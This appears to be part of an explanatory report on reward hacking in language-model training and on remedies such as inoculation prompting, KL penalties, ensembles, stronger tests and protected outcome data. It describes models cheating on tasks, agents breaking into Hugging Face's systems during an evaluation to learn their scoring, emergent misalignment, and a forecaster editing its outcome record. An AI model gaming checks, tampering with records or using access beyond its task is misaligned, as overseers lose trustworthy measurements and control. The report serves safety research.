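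The lowest figure is the most useful for somebody who needs the work done properly, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Undetected cheating would inflate the figure. The evaluation also doesn't show which part of the model's training led to the cheating.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores.

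### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may also behave badly elsewhere. Some of the best-known evidence comes from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect didn't appear when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a security class, so the context of the bad behaviour seems to matter as much as the behaviour itself.

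Inoculation prompting uses the same idea as a remedy. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as passing the tests by any means, and they remove the instruction before people use the model. In a report on its own experiments with inoculation prompting, Anthropic cites one study in which the method prevented emergent misalignment and another in which it reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. But the method leaves the faulty check in place, and developers may struggle to choose an effective instruction in advance. In some of Anthropic's tests, longer training also weakened the effect.

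### How well the remedies work

A KL penalty limits how far training moves the policy from its starting point, but it doesn't correct the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with and without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

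KL divergence is also a poor measure of harm. If the reference model does something with probability ε, a policy can do it every time with a divergence of only log(1/ε). Going from 20% agreement to 100% adds 1.6 nats, and producing the one-in-a-thousand glitch every time adds 6.9. A harmless style change that adds 0.05 nats per token adds 15 over a 300-token answer. A penalty strong enough to prevent the glitch may therefore also prevent useful changes.

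Early stopping takes little compute and can limit the side effects that Dierking and colleagues found, such as a weaker ability to take the other side. But the developer can't tell when to stop from the score being optimised, and needs a separate measure of quality, such as new human judgments. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. It doesn't give an exact stopping point, because that depends on how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others.

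Ensembles combine several reward models by taking the average or the lowest of their scores. They work well against independent noise. In the example with 1,000 drafts and no glitch, averaging four scores with independent noise would raise the chosen draft's quality from 2.29 to 2.90. They don't help if every model overrates the same glitch, or if all of them learned from raters who prefer answers that agree with them. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

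The case for stronger tests rests partly on logic, since a fake repair that fails the tests gets no reward. But the audits show that good tests are hard to write, and adding requirements to an incomplete check can make it wrong. Agents can now do much of the searching for flawed tests. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks that agents flagged, engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' 74% of the time. The audits didn't involve retraining any models, however, so they don't show how much cheating would fall with better tests.

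Fresh human data can correct a reward model where the current policy exploits it, because raters see the exploit as soon as it becomes common. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k, but they didn't test this. Fresh data also can't remove a bias that the raters share, as with the thumbs-up ratings behind the GPT-4o update, which were fresh human data.

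The choice among these remedies depends on what causes the error in the reward. Ensembles and more data have the best support for reducing noise in a reward model, but neither does much to correct a bias among raters. Developers need a separate test for that bias, as OpenAI learned.

### Is a proper scoring rule immune?

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a model can't raise its average score by misreporting its forecast. It can still raise its score by choosing a question whose answer it knows, for example by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting low confidence in it. It can also gain if it can influence the event or the record of what happened.

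Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. An honest forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.21, but a model that can edit the file of outcomes could forecast 0%, record that the event didn't happen, and get a loss of 0. Switching to another proper scoring rule wouldn't help. Under any such rule, the expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the event's probability, so it is highest at either 0% or 100%. A model that controls the record can always get that score by forecasting that probability and recording the matching outcome.

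The record can also be wrong without tampering. If an automated system resolves questions by reading the news and records wrong outcomes because of misleading headlines, the model learns to predict the headlines, just as a model scored against raters learns to predict their answers.

Developers therefore have to protect the outcome data as carefully as they choose the scoring rule. They can keep the data out of the model's reach and have people check a random sample of the resolutions. The sample should include questions on which the model scored well, because corrupted data would make its forecasts look good.
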